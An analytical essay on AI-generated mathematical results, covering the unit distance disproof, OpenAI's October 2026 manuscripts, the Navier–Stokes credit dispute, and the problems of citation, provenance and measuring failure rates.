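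An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The model's proof gave no value for δ. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the proof and gives a value of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026) then tightened every step in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* and reached 0.014. Ignoring constant factors, it takes about 2 × 10²¹ points for the number of pairs per point to double with Sawin's value. With the earlier value, the number of points needed would have about 5 × 10³⁶ digits.

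Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. He kept this number system and used more and more primes. The new proof keeps the primes fixed and uses larger and larger number systems. The simplified version goes roughly as follows, with f standing for the size of the number system:

1. Take an infinite sequence of number systems in which one chosen prime, such as 101, splits into as many factors as possible.
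2. Combine those factors in different ways to get many numbers whose absolute value is exactly 1.
3. Treat each number system as a regular grid in 2f dimensions, and keep the grid points inside a bounded region.
4. Project these points onto the plane. Any two that differ by one of the numbers from step 2 end up exactly 1 apart.

As f grows, the number of points is at most A^f and the number of pairs is at least about B^f, where B is larger than A, so the exponent is at least log B / log A. If A were 100 and B were 110, this lower bound would be about 1.02, however large f became. The argument requires number systems that grow without their grids becoming too sparse, and algebraic number theorists already knew how to build them.

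OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that it was testing on a collection of Erdős problems, without special training in mathematics or a procedure for searching through proofs. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one shot, and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Two OpenAI mathematicians checked the argument and asked outside experts to do the same. One of those experts, Daniel Litt, knew the relevant number theory and soon convinced himself it was right. Another, Victor Wang, notes that the final argument takes only a few pages and that checkers might have been less willing to spend time on a longer one.

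### Known tools and a missed construction

Nearly every tool in the proof already existed. Number theorists had used a similar counting argument to produce single numbers with special properties, and had built infinite sequences of number systems in which chosen primes split. Coding theorists had used grids from such sequences. Alon and colleagues say the new ingredient is letting the size of the number system grow without limit. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine contributors, believes that if someone had assembled the same experts to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's proof. The model therefore recombined existing ideas, in the weak sense of "recombine".

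But nobody had assembled those experts, because hardly anyone thought there was a counterexample to find. Thomas Bloom lists what a mathematician would have needed: serious time for the problem, a willingness to try to disprove something Erdős believed, a hunch that other number systems were worth exploring, and enough knowledge of a specialised part of number theory. Will Sawin explains why someone who had all this might still have given up. If you choose any one larger number system and, as Erdős did, use more and more primes, you get his old bound again. That calculation gives no reason to think a sequence of growing systems would help.

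Jacob Tsimerman's experience counts against Wood's estimate. He was an expert who knew the tools, and he tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size. He also considered growing systems, but thought they were hard to reason about and made no progress. This doesn't refute Wood, because Tsimerman worked on the problem only briefly and Wood imagined a whole team.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, suggests a way to measure how hard such a proof is to find. Imagine giving an expert a series of hints, encoded as k yes-or-no choices, after which the expert needs time t to complete the proof. Someone without the hints could try every combination, so the difficulty is roughly

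2^k + t.

Ten two-way choices give 1,024 combinations, and 30 give about a billion. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the standard construction, and to try number systems of increasing size with primes of limited size. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and much shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof for a related Erdős problem. He adds that a hint that contradicts what experts believe, as the hint to look for a counterexample did, should count for more than its length.

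This measure resembles the sampling calculations for reinforcement learning. A solver that picks hints at random has a 1 in 2^k chance of picking them all correctly. A model that is better at choosing which direction to try has a higher chance.

Gowers at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a disproof, because he could more easily imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things than having a major new idea. He still calls the result a milestone and would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. Litt calls the disproof the first autonomous AI result he finds exciting in itself. He suspects that more well-known problems have short solutions that specialists have missed, either because the specialists share a wrong belief or because the solutions use tools from another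 field.

By any ordinary standard this result is a discovery, because the answer was unknown and most experts expected the opposite. But Bloom points out that it gives discrete geometry no powerful new tools, whereas a proof of the conjecture probably would have. In Boden's terms, the model combined existing ideas and explored the field without transforming it.

Other models may also be able to find the solution. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent system, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the same problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea as OpenAI's solution. The team chose the problem after OpenAI had announced that solution, and choosing a problem known to be solvable is itself a hint. But the experiment suggests that the idea wasn't a fluke of OpenAI's model.

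A single long rollout can also contain a search, although exploration is usually thought to get its variety from many separate rollouts. Arul Shankar, who read the reasoning that OpenAI shared, found that the model tried a great many approaches, devoted most of its effort to counterexamples, and worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea. The model doesn't have to begin with the right approach if it can recognise a bad one and move on. Training that rewards only final answers could encourage this habit, although OpenAI hasn't published evidence that it did so here.

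### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger collection from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports, citing the online repository, that the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems.

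The number of families, 372, is a better count of separate findings than the number of manuscripts, because a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Some reports give 719 manuscripts instead of 722 because OpenAI withdrew three on 7 October over a sign error in a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and the number of families stayed at 372.

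About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof at that point, or around 156 results if each family has one main result. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the result is new or important. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

Several of the claims would be major results if they hold up. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate hard problems, and of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians hadn't confirmed these claims. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group on how to release the work, but that the group said its involvement was not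 an endorsement.

Researchers have at least started to use the manuscripts. One manuscript argues that five colours aren't enough for the plane-colouring problem in FrontierMath Erdős, which would leave six or seven as the answer. *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (2026) applies a theorem and a proof method from that manuscript to a related question about large sets of points with no two at distance 1. Its acknowledgements credit Claude with the key observation, the write-up and a Lean proof, and GPT with auditing the paper. The paper shows that the manuscript contains something useful, but it isn't an independent review of the claim about five colours.

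The average of three hours understates the time the results took. If OpenAI spent about three hours on every problem, including the failures, then 4,000 problems took 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 families of results. That is still far too little time for the millions of attempts that a very rare solution would need. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, says that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. With one attempt per problem and a one-in-a-million chance of success on each, 4,000 problems would almost certainly have produced no solutions. If the proofs are right and OpenAI didn't make a great many attempts at each problem, the trained model must find solutions to some open problems fairly often.

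### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it doesn't. OpenAI's model constructed a flow in which a vortex forms and intensifies until the flow breaks down after a finite time. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's agents worked for about 88 hours, and that writing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, said that the problem was "apparently" solved and that the proof still needed review.

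The main dispute is about where the method came from. Two mathematicians, Buckmaster and Alpöge, had been working on the same problem. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that their work had influenced the result. He said the model had solved a related problem, about the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, by completely different means. But he also said its proof for Navier–Stokes used a method similar to theirs, and that the work took place over the weekend. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI had already heard about their progress by then.

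OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the two approaches appeared to be different. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) also quotes an OpenAI statement that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, though the company "cannot rule out" the possibility. OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

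A Lean proof shows that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not whether the model invented the method or learned it from someone's conversation. Similar methods don't prove copying either, since experts often independently choose the most promising approach.

Altman has also said that OpenAI began the effort after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. Even if OpenAI learned no details of a method, the rumour was a valuable hint by Gowers' measure, because knowing that a famous problem is within reach of current models justifies using far more computation than anyone would risk on a problem that might be hopeless. The Indian Express says the effort used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars. The result is strong evidence of what OpenAI's system can prove, but weaker evidence that it could have chosen the problem and the approach without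 help.

### Answers from the literature or the user

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found solutions that other people had already published, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. A website can list a problem as open because its editors don't know of a solution in an obscure paper, and finding that paper is a useful search result rather than a mathematical discovery.

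Partial borrowing is harder to detect. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an early version of Astra. OpenAI at first said in its press release that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without citing them properly. The theorems can still be new, but the model's contribution was closer to existing work than the announcement implied.

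Wood raises the same concern about the unit distance proof, which didn't properly cite closely related work. If a human author left out such references, colleagues would assume the author hadn't known about the work and had found the ideas independently. A language model has probably seen the papers in training, so readers can't tell from a missing citation whether the model worked out an idea or remembered it.

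The user can supply the crucial information too. In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, Claude contributed only what it added to those findings, and judging that contribution would require the full conversation. The same applies to mathematical results. *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, in Business Standard, reports that the advisory group had asked AI companies to disclose their models, prompts and computing costs. OpenAI's October release included estimates of the computation and summaries of the reasoning for ten families, but it didn't name the model. According to International Business Times Australia, it didn't include the prompts either.

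### Tests with a fixed list of problems

A list of successes is weak evidence of a model's ability unless readers also know how many problems it failed to solve. A model that solves 1% of open problems will solve ten out of 1,000, and an announcement of those ten looks the same as one from a model that solved ten out of ten. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten of the August solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. That estimate covers only the successes, so it doesn't show how often the model fails. The October release is more informative about the failure rate because it gives the approximate number of problems posed, although OpenAI chose them.

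Wood points out that reports of successes also leave out the times a model wrongly claimed to have a proof. These failures matter because experts have to spend time finding the mistakes. She expects it will often be easier for a model to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

Eleven mathematicians set the First Proof challenge in February 2026 to try to avoid some of these problems. They chose ten lemmas, or minor theorems, from their own research whose proofs they hadn't yet published, so a model couldn't simply look up the answers. Scientific American reported that no language model came close to solving all ten. OpenAI ran an internal model on the whole set, but its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that people chose the best of a few attempts for some problems, so the evaluation wasn't properly controlled. These results also predate the unit distance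 proof and come from weaker models than those behind the later claims.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark comes closer to a controlled test because it uses a fixed list of 68 open problems and a fixed budget. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) within that budget and reportedly five (7%) over all attempts. With only two successes, the true rate within the budget could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, if the 68 were a random sample of similar problems.

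These figures are lower than OpenAI's October total would suggest, with about one family of results for every 11 problems posed. But OpenAI used a different model in October, and its list may have contained easier problems. The Epoch result is better evidence of how often a current model solves an open problem that someone else has chosen. The gap between two and five also shows how much a model's results depend on the budget. DeepMind's formal proof search similarly solved only nine of 353 problems.

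### The missing comparison with a base model

None of these tests measures what reinforcement learning contributed. That would require giving the same problems to the trained model and its base model, and OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison for any of the results. OpenAI did measure how its models' success rate on the unit distance problem changed with the amount of computation they could use. The same measurement on the base model would show whether training made a rare solution common or enabled the model to find it for the first time.

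If a base model needed 10,000 attempts to solve a problem, and each attempt used as much computation as the average October result, the comparison would take the equivalent of 30,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking for that problem alone. No group of experts could read 10,000 long proofs, so Lean would have to check them. The comparison would also have to distinguish failures caused by rambling from failures to find the idea.

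Undisclosed training data also makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning contributed to OpenAI's unit distance proof. The base model, like ProRL's, may already have learned from a reinforcement-learned model, so a strong result from it wouldn't show that human text was enough. Later training may also have included worked solutions to related problems, in which case the final model's advantage could come from those supervised examples and not from its own exploration. Nobody outside OpenAI can currently tell whether the base model would find the proof's construction once in 100 attempts or less than once in a million.
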